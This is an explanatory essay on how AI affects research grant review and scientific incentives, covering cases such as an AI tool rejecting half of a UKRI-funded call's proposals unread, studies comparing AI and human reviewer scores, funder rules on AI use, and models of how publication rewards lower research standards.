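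Fox's question was a poor test even for its intended purpose, because it didn't define DEI and almost any study of people could relate "at all" to diversity. The correct answer for an edition of letters by Black soldiers in the American Civil War would be yes, but that answer doesn't show whether the edition promotes a political view or is good history.

At ten minutes per grant, the NEH's specialists could have checked ChatGPT's answers for all 1,162 in about 194 hours, or one working week for five people. They worked at the agency and had already annotated the grants, so a shortage of experts does not explain what happened. The people drawing up the list did not need the specialists' agreement.

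More careful checking would have saved some grants that had nothing to do with DEI, but it would not have made the cancellations lawful. Even if specialists had corrected all of ChatGPT's mistakes, the government would still have been cancelling grants because of the views they expressed, and the list would still have come from a team with no authority to cancel grants.

### Half of the proposals in a cybersecurity competition

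CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, wanted to pick good projects rather than pursue a political aim, and it had many experts among its members. UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds the network. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for projects of up to nine months, with about £580,000 to give away and a maximum of £50,000 per project. One suggested topic was how to avoid automation bias and keep "meaningful human control" when people work with AI.

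In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it would recruit reviewers from its members and that a panel would consider the applications after review. It said it "may use AI tools in initial assessment", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and the panel would make the final ranking decisions. In an online talk that month, CRANE mentioned its own use of AI in only one line on a slide.

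*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 25 September 2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals in the call before any person saw them. Two weeks earlier, Chapman had promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision" at UKRI.

The wording of the call did not quite rule out such a rejection, although an applicant could easily have taken it as a promise that somebody would read every proposal. The assurance about accountable reviewers did not help the rejected half of applicants, because reviewers are accountable only for the reviews they write and nobody had reviewed those proposals.

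The timetable made a shortcut attractive. Applications closed on 31 July and CRANE had promised results by 11 September, which left six weeks, mostly in August, to collect reviews and hold a panel meeting. The grants' small size is another reason to economise on reviewing. If three reviewers each spend three hours on a proposal, their time is worth £60 an hour, and one proposal in five succeeds, reviewing costs £2,700 for every grant awarded. That is about 5 per cent of a £50,000 grant but 27 per cent of a £10,000 one, the smallest of CRANE's three standard sizes. Cheap triage can therefore be sensible for small grants if it rejects the right proposals.

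CRANE agreed to review all the applications again after criticism from academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The report appeared on 5 October, when the earliest projects should have been starting, so the triage probably lost the network more time than it saved.

The new review could also test the tool, like the water company's practical tests for low-scoring applicants, as long as the reviewers do not know which proposals the tool rejected.

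### How closely an AI model agrees with reviewers

Funders normally keep unsuccessful proposals and reviewers' scores confidential, so researchers have rarely been able to test AI on them. UKRI gave Thelwall and colleagues access to 2,267 proposals from four competitions in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. One of UKRI's councils paid for the study.

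Thelwall and colleagues had six AI models score the proposals using UKRI's published criteria. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers took the average. Its scores were higher than the reviewers' and much closer together. In one competition, the reviewers' average was 4.37 (standard deviation 0.82), while Gemma's was 4.70 (standard deviation 0.29). A pass mark of 4 on Gemma's scores would have let almost everything through. The researchers therefore compared the model's and the reviewers' rankings of the proposals instead of their scores.

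They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here is a made-up example with five proposals.

| Proposal | Reviewers' rank | AI's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

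When there are no ties, the correlation between two rankings of *n* proposals is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1),

which here is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The two rankings agree on which proposal is better in six of the ten possible pairs, when guessing would get five right on average.

Gemma did slightly worse. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the panel members' average provisional scores. If the reviewers' average is correct, someone who used Gemma's scores to choose the better of two proposals would be right between 57 and 61 per cent of the time.

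The reviewers' own scores correlated with one another at only 0.24, which may seem to make Gemma as good as a reviewer. But the 0.26 compares Gemma with an average, in which some of the reviewers' individual quirks cancel out. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19. To put a human on the same footing as Gemma, one can use a standard formula. If any two reviewers correlate at *r*, one reviewer should correlate with the average of *n* others at

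*r* × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

With *r* = 0.24 and three others, this gives 0.34, which is the fairer figure to set beside Gemma's 0.26.

These correlations give an idea of what a funder risks by rejecting half of its proposals on one opinion, although CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma. Here, a proposal counts as one of the best if its average score from three reviewers is in the top fifth, and scores are assumed to follow a bell curve.

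| Who chooses what to reject | Best proposals lost if half are rejected | Best proposals lost if a tenth are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 50% | 10% |
| An AI model like Gemma | about 35% | about 4% |
| One additional reviewer | about 30% | about 3% |

A single human reader would do only a little better than the model. Rejecting half of the proposals based on any one reading is the larger mistake. A funder that rejects only the lowest-ranked tenth takes a much smaller risk, whether a person or a model does the ranking.

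Gemma did worse when compared with the panel. Its scores correlated with those of individual panel members at 0.14, while the members' scores correlated with one another at 0.38. Panel members may use the scale more consistently because they each score many proposals. They have also read the same reviews, which probably explains part of their agreement. The panel sees only proposals that reviewers liked, so differences between those proposals are harder to detect.

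Stronger models might do better. UKRI required the proposals to stay on a secure offline system, so Thelwall and colleagues could use only models they could download and run there on modest equipment. They chose Gemma in November 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The models they tested also had only the sections on the project's vision and approach, so they had to score the team, budget and ethics without the relevant pages, which reviewers could read.

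Even so, no model can agree very closely with reviewers who disagree so much among themselves. By the same reasoning as before, a model that perfectly captured what the reviewers' opinions had in common would correlate with the average of three reviewers at only about 0.7, because the rest of that average is personal taste and chance.

A smaller study that Thelwall and colleagues cite tested Gemma on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with experts' scores when it was given only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it was given the full text. The difference could be due to chance in so small a sample. But if a model's scores match experts' scores just as well when it isn't given the methods, the match probably doesn't come from checking the methods.

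### Who was right?

Whether a model agrees with reviewers does not establish whether its scores are right. Thelwall and colleagues note that reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, and that in a field with rival schools of thought, a score may depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. A model whose scores had a correlation of 1 with reviewers' scores would reproduce these tendencies. If Gemma scored the sensor proposal low and the reviewers scored it high, Gemma might have missed the clever part of the design, or the reviewers might have forgotten about the pumps.

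Later results settle some of these disagreements, but slowly and imperfectly. A good idea for a vaccine may fail because of unforeseeable side effects. Rejected proposals usually produce no results. The water company needed only 100 hours to test its low-scoring applicants, but a funder that gave £300,000 to each of 100 low-scoring proposals would spend £30 million and then wait years for results.

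Thelwall and colleagues still prefer to give experts priority, because they have specialist knowledge and can respond to new developments, such as an emerging virus. They see room for AI where its mistakes would matter less, such as replacing one of several reviewers or the lottery that some funders use to choose among acceptable proposals. Even AI scores that correlate only weakly with experts' scores are better than a lottery at picking the proposals experts would have liked. But if a funder relied on AI scores, applicants would start tailoring their proposals to the AI, which they can't do with a lottery.

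### Triage with a second look

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to screen grant proposals but has people check the rejections. It introduced the system partly because its reviewers complained about receiving too many immature proposals. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the figures for one round of biomedical grants. Three algorithms, which the foundation had trained on its successful past applications, flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of these and rejected the other 76. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, 34 of which received funding.

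The two reviewers overruled the algorithms in more than a third of cases, so their check was clearly more than a formality. The foundation also risked little, because even if the 76 rejected proposals had been as good as the rest, they would have won only three or four of the 34 grants, and they were presumably weaker. But the specialists' workload fell by just 11 per cent, compared with the half that CRANE saved. Triage this cautious cannot offset a 57 per cent rise in applications, as seen in the group of funders described earlier.

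Algorithms trained on past winners also learn what the foundation used to like. They may flag a proposal because it is immature, or because it resembles nothing the foundation has funded before. The two people who check the flagged proposals can correct this only if they recognise unusual ideas.

Another approach is to help reviewers read faster. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that breaks a foundation's criteria into 228 small points and judges each separately, using evidence from the application. A reviewer can inspect and correct the judgements. If the system reported that the engineer had dealt with the pumps' vibration, the reviewer could go to the evidence for that point without searching through every attachment.

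Such a system makes each statement about the application easier to verify. But it may not make reviewers more accurate, just as a clearer display hardly improved the accuracy of people supervising a computer-using agent. A proposal can also be based on a bad idea even if it has evidence for each of 228 points.

### What reviewers may hand over

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, has much stricter rules. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, March 2026) bars reviewers from delegating any part of the evaluation to AI. They may not use it to judge a proposal's novelty, to summarise a proposal in place of reading it in full, or to write a first draft of the review, even if they then revise the draft. They may use AI to polish their language and look up information on the topic.

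A separate confidentiality rule bars reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to an online tool such as ChatGPT. Running a model on their own computer solves that problem, but they still may not use it to summarise the proposal, because understanding the proposal is the reviewer's job.

The ban on AI drafts makes sense given automation bias, since a reviewer who starts from a finished judgement may never form one of his own. But the ERC can rarely see how a reviewer produced his report, so a careless reviewer can break the rule, save several hours and probably get away with it. The rule may also deter a conscientious reviewer from asking an AI whether his review has missed something important, although that might catch a mistake. And it gives nobody more time to read, so a reviewer with too many proposals is as tempted to cut corners as before.

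In the United States, the NIH has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques since 2023. Since September 2025, it has also limited each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications a year. It introduced the limit after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round.

The NIH's limit of six applications a year gives a researcher who would have sent twelve a reason to drop the six weakest. But it doesn't restrain a researcher who used to send two a year and can write six with AI. If many researchers did that, the NIH's reviewers would have three times as many applications from them to read, all within the limit.

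### UKRI's eight measures

UKRI allows applicants to use generative AI, but its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* tells them to take care with the output and not to enter other people's personal data without consent. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses proposals, beginning in October. The right-hand column of the table gives their likely effects on the people involved.

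| Measure | Likely effect on incentives |
|---|---|
| Limits on applications where UKRI expects many | Universities send their best proposals but have to choose them |
| Larger and longer grants for government priorities | A mistake costs more, so thorough checking is easier to justify |
| More freedom for the staff who run competitions | They can check large grants more closely, or choose whatever is quickest |
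| Interviews for higher-risk grants | Applicants have to understand what they submit |
| More use of distributed peer review | Applying costs time, because applicants review one another |
| A trial of triage by UKRI staff | Staff can save reviewers' time by rejecting proposals themselves |
| A trial of weighted criteria | Applicants concentrate on whatever carries the most weight |
| A trial of AI on past applications | UKRI can find out how AI performs before it affects anyone |

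Limits on applications move triage from the funder to the universities. One recent UKRI competition based each institution's limit on its number of research staff, and another allowed each institution to lead only one application. Salmon cites a UKRI-commissioned review, which warned that universities may have less experience of selecting proposals and may choose badly. A university that has to pick one proposal from thirty in a fortnight has the same reasons as CRANE to let an AI do it, and its choice will attract less attention.

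Larger grants mean fewer decisions, but they do not suit every field. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, told Salmon's publication in November that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences.

### Applicants who review one another

In distributed peer review, every applicant must assess some of the other proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If each proposal needs five reviews, each applicant writes five, however many people apply.

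*Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* asks applicants competing for time on Britain's public AI computers to rate each proposal from one to five stars, on criteria such as its ambition and whether the research needs more computing power. The applicants know the field and the aims of the competition, so the funder keeps some expert checking.

UKRI's pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The funder no longer spends weeks finding willing reviewers, because applicants must take part in the reviewing to win a grant. The time savings do not show whether the pilot chose better or worse projects than a panel would have.

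Requiring applicants to review also restores a little of the cost of applying that AI removed. In the earlier example, a proposal that cost $600 to write with AI was worth sending for a $60,000 grant if its chance of success was above 1 per cent. Ten hours of reviewing at $60 an hour would raise that threshold to 2 per cent, which would deter some hopeless applications but still leave far more than before AI. The burden is also uneven, because reviewing can be hard on early-career and part-time researchers. UKRI (2026) acknowledged this for a 2026 competition on making AI systems easier to explain, and let other members of an applicant's team do the reviewing.

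Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their rivals. A funder can remove most of this incentive by dividing the proposals into two pools with separate budgets and having the applicants in each pool review the other pool's proposals. Stopping applicants from handing their reviews to AI is harder. A researcher who has to write five reviews by Friday, and gains nothing from writing them well, is in much the same position as the staff engineer who passed on an assessment unread. If all five reviewers of the sensor proposal used the same model, the funder would get little more than one opinion from their reports.

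### Trying the machine on old decisions

UKRI's AI trial will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions UKRI made. Nobody loses a grant if the AI performs badly, and UKRI can test stronger models than Gemma on complete proposals. However, because the comparison is with past decisions, the trial can show whether AI would have made similar choices but not whether those choices were good. The study by Thelwall and colleagues has the same limitation.

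UKRI could learn more by studying proposals on which the AI and the panel disagreed. Specialists could reread a few dozen of them, without knowing which verdict came from the AI, and say which reasons were better. They could also check how the funded projects turned out. If the AI had given the sensor a low score because of the pumps, and the sensor later failed for that reason, this would count in the AI's favour even though it had disagreed with the panel.

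Thelwall and colleagues point out that UKRI designs its competitions but largely leaves the outcome to the academics who review applications and sit on panels. If AI takes over part of the academics' work, UKRI becomes responsible for those decisions, including any mistakes.

Triage by UKRI's own staff shifts responsibility in the same way. Staff can reliably reject a proposal that is outside the competition's scope or has no budget. They are less able to judge a complete, polished proposal on a subject they do not know, and AI has made such proposals common. An official with twenty of these to assess in an afternoon may not be able to tell whether a proposed sensor would work, but she can quickly see where the applicant works and how many grants he has won.

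## How rewards for prestige crowd out slow, checkable research

An official who can't tell whether an applicant's proposed sensor would work can still find out in a minute that a good university employs him and how many grants he has won. If she judges him by these facts, she is relying on prestige. Appointment committees and journal editors are often in the same position. They may not be able to judge a result, but they can see who produced it and which journal published it.

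Suppose two engineers study how floors crack. One visits forty pumping stations every month for three years and publishes a single paper with all her measurements, so that anyone can repeat the analysis. The other runs computer simulations and publishes two papers a year. A committee without a specialist compares one paper with six and appoints him. He then trains students, who learn to work as he does. The first engineer's mistakes are also easier to find than his, because she published her data.

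Neither has cheated, and he may believe that simulations are the better method. Her paper could be more useful to a water company than all six of his, but the committee would need a specialist and several days to find out.

Committees have come to expect more papers. According to research cited in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had published an average of 22 papers, up from 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

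### A model of careful and careless laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model to show how rewards for publishing could lower standards even if every scientist is honest. It contains 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods. Rigour takes time, so in each time step a lab starts a new study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

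Each lab also has a power, *W*, which is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. A lab could achieve perfect power by declaring that every effect exists, but it would then be wrong whenever one didn't. The false-positive rate, *α*, is the probability of reporting an effect that doesn't exist:

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

Greater power raises this rate and greater effort lowers it. With *W* = 0.8 and *e* = 75, the rate is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75), or 5 per cent. If the lab cuts its effort to 10, the rate rises to 0.8 / 3, or about 27 per cent. The lab also starts 28 per cent more studies, because *h* rises from 0.625 to 0.8.

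Its published papers increase much more than that. Journals in the model publish every positive result from a new study and no negative ones, and only one in ten of the ideas that labs test is true. A study therefore leads to a paper with probability

0.1*W* + 0.9*α*.

The table applies these formulas to 100 time steps, the expected lifetime of a lab in the model.

| Effort | Studies | Published papers | Papers that are true | Papers that are false |
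|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 68 | 8 | 60 |

A lab that cuts its effort from 75 to 10 publishes more than three times as many papers. The careless lab even makes slightly more true discoveries, because the calculation keeps its statistical power the same. But readers can't tell which of its papers are true. A paper picked at random from the careful lab has almost a two-in-three chance of being true, compared with one in four for the careless lab.

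At the end of each time step in the model, one lab closes and another opens. The new lab copies its methods, with occasional small random changes, from whichever of ten randomly chosen labs has gained most from publishing. When Smaldino and McElreath let effort change in this way, effort kept falling and false discoveries kept rising. Labs that happened to be less careful published more and new labs copied them, so standards fell without any lab intending to lower them.

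The advantage of cutting effort is smaller when more of the tested ideas are true. If half were true instead of a tenth, the lab that cut its effort from 75 to 10 would publish 1.6 times as many papers instead of 3.3 times as many. Fields with good theories should therefore face less pressure to cut effort than fields where people test hunches, though careless labs would still publish more.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for evidence of the process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this showed no sign of improving despite decades of advice to use larger samples. The model would predict this lack of progress, but many researchers also misunderstand statistics, which could produce the same result.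 Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that careers rarely depend on the number of papers alone, and that plenty of scientists use rigorous methods. Their model shows that the argument is consistent, but it doesn't measure how far any particular field has declined.

### Why replication is not enough in the model

Replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds, should expose careless labs. Smaldino and McElreath ran simulations under conditions that favoured this. Journals published all replications, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding.

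In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, 1 per cent of studies were replications at first. The share slowly rose to about 8 per cent, but effort still collapsed. When they fixed the share at 25 or 50 per cent, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

To find out why, they compared careful labs (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15). They print the values as 0.75 and 0.15, but their false-positive rates match 75 and 15. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average, but the most successful labs were still careless ones that nobody had caught.

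Copying successful labs can spread careless research even when carelessness lowers a lab's average result, as a simplified calculation shows. Over 100 time steps, a careless lab publishes about 20 papers, 14 of them false, and a careful one publishes about 8, 3 of them false. Suppose each false paper has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which takes the equivalent of 100 papers off the lab's total. On average, the careless lab then finishes at 20 − 70 = −50 and the careful one at 8 − 15 = −7. But 49 per cent of careless labs are never caught and finish at 20. If a new lab copies the most successful of five careless and five careful labs, it will almost always copy a careless one, because there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the five careless labs was never caught.

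The result therefore depends on how strongly a field favours its stars. If funders and students spread themselves more evenly across labs, average performance would matter more and replication would offer better protection.

### One manuscript under different names

Papers count equally in the model, but a famous author or journal can make one paper worth many others. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name affects reviewers. Two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was early in his career and had 42. Both worked at the same institute.

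The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author. They then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it. Nobody had posted the paper online, so the reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
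|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |

At these rates, if an editor rejects the paper whenever either of two reviewers recommends rejection, it has a 12 per cent chance of passing review under Inoua's name and a 60 per cent chance under Smith's.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions. They might reasonably have expected a laureate's paper to be better than average, but they had the whole manuscript and could have judged from it whether the data supported the conclusions. They seem to have relied on the name in place of some of the checking.

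The experiment used one paper and an exceptionally famous author, and the difference between two ordinary professors would presumably be much smaller. In normal practice, reviewers may also learn the author's name before they agree to review. In the experiment, reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua gave milder reviews than those who accepted an anonymous one, which partly offset his disadvantage.

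*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked for a similar effect in 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences chose their own reviewing methods, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

### A grant that leads to more grants

An early success can also lead to later ones. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhD graduates grants of up to €250,000. The funder ranks applicants by their review scores and supports everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost the same scores, so luck largely determined which of them won.

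Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in other grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. In 2018, 28 per cent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the losers. Yet the first grant did not visibly increase the winners' publications or citations.

Later, 26 per cent of the narrow winners won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. This is partly because 59 per cent of the winners applied for one, but only 40 per cent of the losers did. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded one time in four, about 15 per cent of them would have won, which would close roughly a third of the gap.

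The rest may come from reviewers who were impressed by the first grant, but the grant also gave winners time and money that may have helped them write better proposals. Bol and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Publications and citations may also miss improvements in the quality of a researcher's work.

### What prestige gets right

The sociologist Robert Merton, whose work inspired the study of Dutch grants, also gave a reason for trusting eminent scientists. As *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* summarises it, others have already judged the quality of their past work. An editor who relies on a good reputation uses the results of many earlier checks with almost no effort.

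The Dutch data give this some support. Applicants whom reviewers ranked higher had more publications and citations both before and after the competition. The ranking was therefore informative, even though it could not distinguish between applicants near the cut-off.

Prestige can be an accurate guide to quality and still lead an editor to reject most of the good work. Suppose a journal with room for 100 papers receives 100 from famous authors, of which 70 are sound, and 900 from unknown authors, of which 270 are sound. An editor with no time to read them can publish the famous authors' papers and get 70 sound ones. Choosing at random would give her about 34, so she is right to go by the names, but she rejects 270 of the 340 sound papers.

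Reputation also becomes less informative if editors rely on it too much. A past publication is evidence that somebody checked the work. But if the journal accepted it because of the author's name, the next editor who is impressed by it is trusting a check that nobody did.

### More papers and less informative prose

AI makes papers easier to write and harder to judge by their style. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. It compared each author's output before and after their first abstract whose choice of words resembled AI writing.

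Authors who began using AI posted 36 per cent more papers than similar authors who had not, in a repository for physics, mathematics and related subjects. The increase was 53 per cent in a biology repository and 60 per cent in one for social science and law. The largest increases, of almost 90 per cent, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions in the biology and social science repositories, probably because AI saved them much of the work of writing in a second language.

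Kusumegi and colleagues then measured how complex the writing was by the length of its words and sentences. Papers that people seemed to have written themselves were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

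The reversal suggests that AI gives weak work an impressive style, but reviewers may simply dislike prose that sounds like AI. The study also can't establish that AI caused the increase in papers, because it counts authors as AI users only after they post a paper with signs of AI. People may therefore appear to adopt AI just when they are becoming more productive. The data cover the weaker models of 2023 and 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later models to have much larger effects.

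They warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Researchers outside the English-speaking world would then lose some of what they have gained. An author in Jakarta may now write as fluently as one at Harvard, but that won't help if editors stop giving weight to fluency.

Faster writing also increases the advantage of quick research. Suppose a careful study takes nine months of research, a quick one takes three, and writing up either takes three more. Someone who does quick studies finishes twice as many papers as someone who does careful ones. If AI cuts the writing to two weeks, the ratio rises to 2.7. AI could reduce this advantage if it sped up the careful part of the work, for example by finding errors in the first engineer's measurements.

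AI may also influence which questions researchers choose. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI as a research tool, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research teams 1.37 years sooner.

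The AI papers covered a range of subjects about 4.6 per cent narrower than other papers did. Hao and colleagues measured this by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie near one another, then calculating how far a sample of papers spread. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

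The 4.6 per cent is a difference between two groups of papers. Science as a whole has not shrunk by that much, because AI papers made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

The narrowing seems to come mainly from the availability of data. AI works best where a lot of data already exists, so scientists who want to use AI have a reason to choose those topics. The engineer who spends three years collecting the first measurements of cracking floors makes later AI research possible, but the people who analyse her data may get most of the citations.

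More encouragingly, Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who began using AI for writing cited more books, and that their references were slightly newer and less famous. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because a researcher can read widely and still choose a popular topic. For instance, the AI-assisted grant proposals that Qian and colleagues studied stayed closer to what agencies had just funded.

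### Mathematics after the famous problems

Solving a famous problem has long brought mathematicians prestige that was hard to earn without real insight. Few people could judge a new theory about high-dimensional shapes, but many more could see when it settled a question that others had failed to answer for decades.

AI has weakened that connection. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems to test and display their systems. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the field.

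The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying a solution until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies announce results faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics will accumulate true statements without gaining many ideas.

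Credit goes mainly to whoever solves the problem. A young mathematician who spends two years turning an AI's 300-page proof into a clear chapter may have done more for other people's understanding than the person who solved it, but she can't claim to have solved a famous problem. If appointment committees keep rewarding solutions, it would be better for her career to run an AI on the next problem.

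In June 2026, a working group convened by the mathematician Jim Portegies issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026)*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It warns that hiring and funding may come to favour the use of AI for its own sake, and that researchers may choose problems because AI can handle them. It also objects to companies announcing results in press releases before other mathematicians have the information they need to evaluate them. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American.

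Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Proofs and Prompts' Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics” (2026)*, he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. Mathematicians may have to work out together what an AI's proof means, as they did with that one.

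AI can also make proofs easier to trust. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The conjecture was that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. The disproof passed Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle.

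A referee of an ordinary proof may spend months on it and still miss a gap. If the proof is written in Lean, the program checks the steps, and she can concentrate on whether the theorem in the file is the one its authors describe. That still takes care. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if they are natural numbers, so someone who overlooks this may prove a different statement from the one he intended. The Leiden Declaration identifies this translation between ordinary mathematics and code as a weak point. But a page or two of definitions is much easier to check than a long proof.

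When results are easy to check, the author's name also matters less. If Lean accepts a proof by an unknown student, a referee has as much reason to believe it as one by a Fields medallist. Reviewers like those in the experiment by Huber and colleagues would then have less reason to let a name influence whether they believe the result.

People would still have to decide whether a result matters, and Lean can't help with that. A computer could produce a million correct theorems that nobody has any use for. The Hirsch result clearly matters because it affects the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints. The method moves from corner to corner along edges, and the disproof means that no rule for choosing edges can guarantee it a short route from every starting corner. That conclusion is useful before anyone has simplified the proof, so the medallists' complaint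 about true-or-false answers doesn't apply equally to every problem. But it took people who know optimisation to see why the question was important.

As correct proofs become plentiful, readers may choose which ones to read by the fame of the problem or of the company that solved it. With AI, readers of mathematics may therefore rely less on prestige to judge whether a proof is correct, but more on prestige to decide what to read.

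Most other subjects have nothing like Lean. Even if the first engineer publishes her data and code, no program can use them to check whether she placed the instruments correctly.

### Funding people by their record

Rees and Wilsdon, who collected the figures on rising grant applications, want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to what applicants have already done. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees describes a "quality compression" in which AI improves weak proposals until they are hard to tell from excellent ones. He wants funders to judge what AI agents cannot simulate, such as a record of delivering good ideas, taking into account how long the applicant has been working.

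According to *Times Higher Education's Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders could use AI to compare applicants' claims with their records and shortlist those whose claims match. A polished proposal would then be much less useful to applicants whose records don't support it. The applicant for the sensor grant could have AI write an excellent proposal within hours, but his record would still show whether he had spent the past five years building sensors.

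A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, but AI can still inflate it. Scientists studied by Kusumegi and colleagues posted between a third and three-fifths more papers after they began using AI. A funder that counts papers would reward them for the increase. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, such a funder would choose the lab with 26 papers, most of them false, over the one with 8.

In the Dutch grants, two applicants with nearly equal scores had very different prospects after one narrowly won. Another risk is that this early luck will count for more if later panels pay more attention to past grants. RoRI reports that Rees and Wilsdon recognise the danger of concentrating money on people who have already succeeded, and want funders to be open about how they assess applicants.

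Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, welcome the proposal's protections for groups who might lose out, such as reserved funding, but doubt that these are enough. They describe a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news services treat a language with few speakers. She has no dataset or news industry partner, so she may need a year to make the project possible. A rival who wants to study an English-language service already has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if it always chooses this way, nobody will study the smaller language.

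Making allowance for her career stage would lower the standard she has to meet, but she would still have no dataset. Trattner and LaRosa therefore suggest small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they remove. For the cracking floors, such a grant might pay for six months of measurements at five stations, enough to show whether a sensor could detect the cracks. The funder could then check a result before committing £300,000, and the applicant would have evidence that didn't depend on earlier grants.

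### Changing what earns a reward

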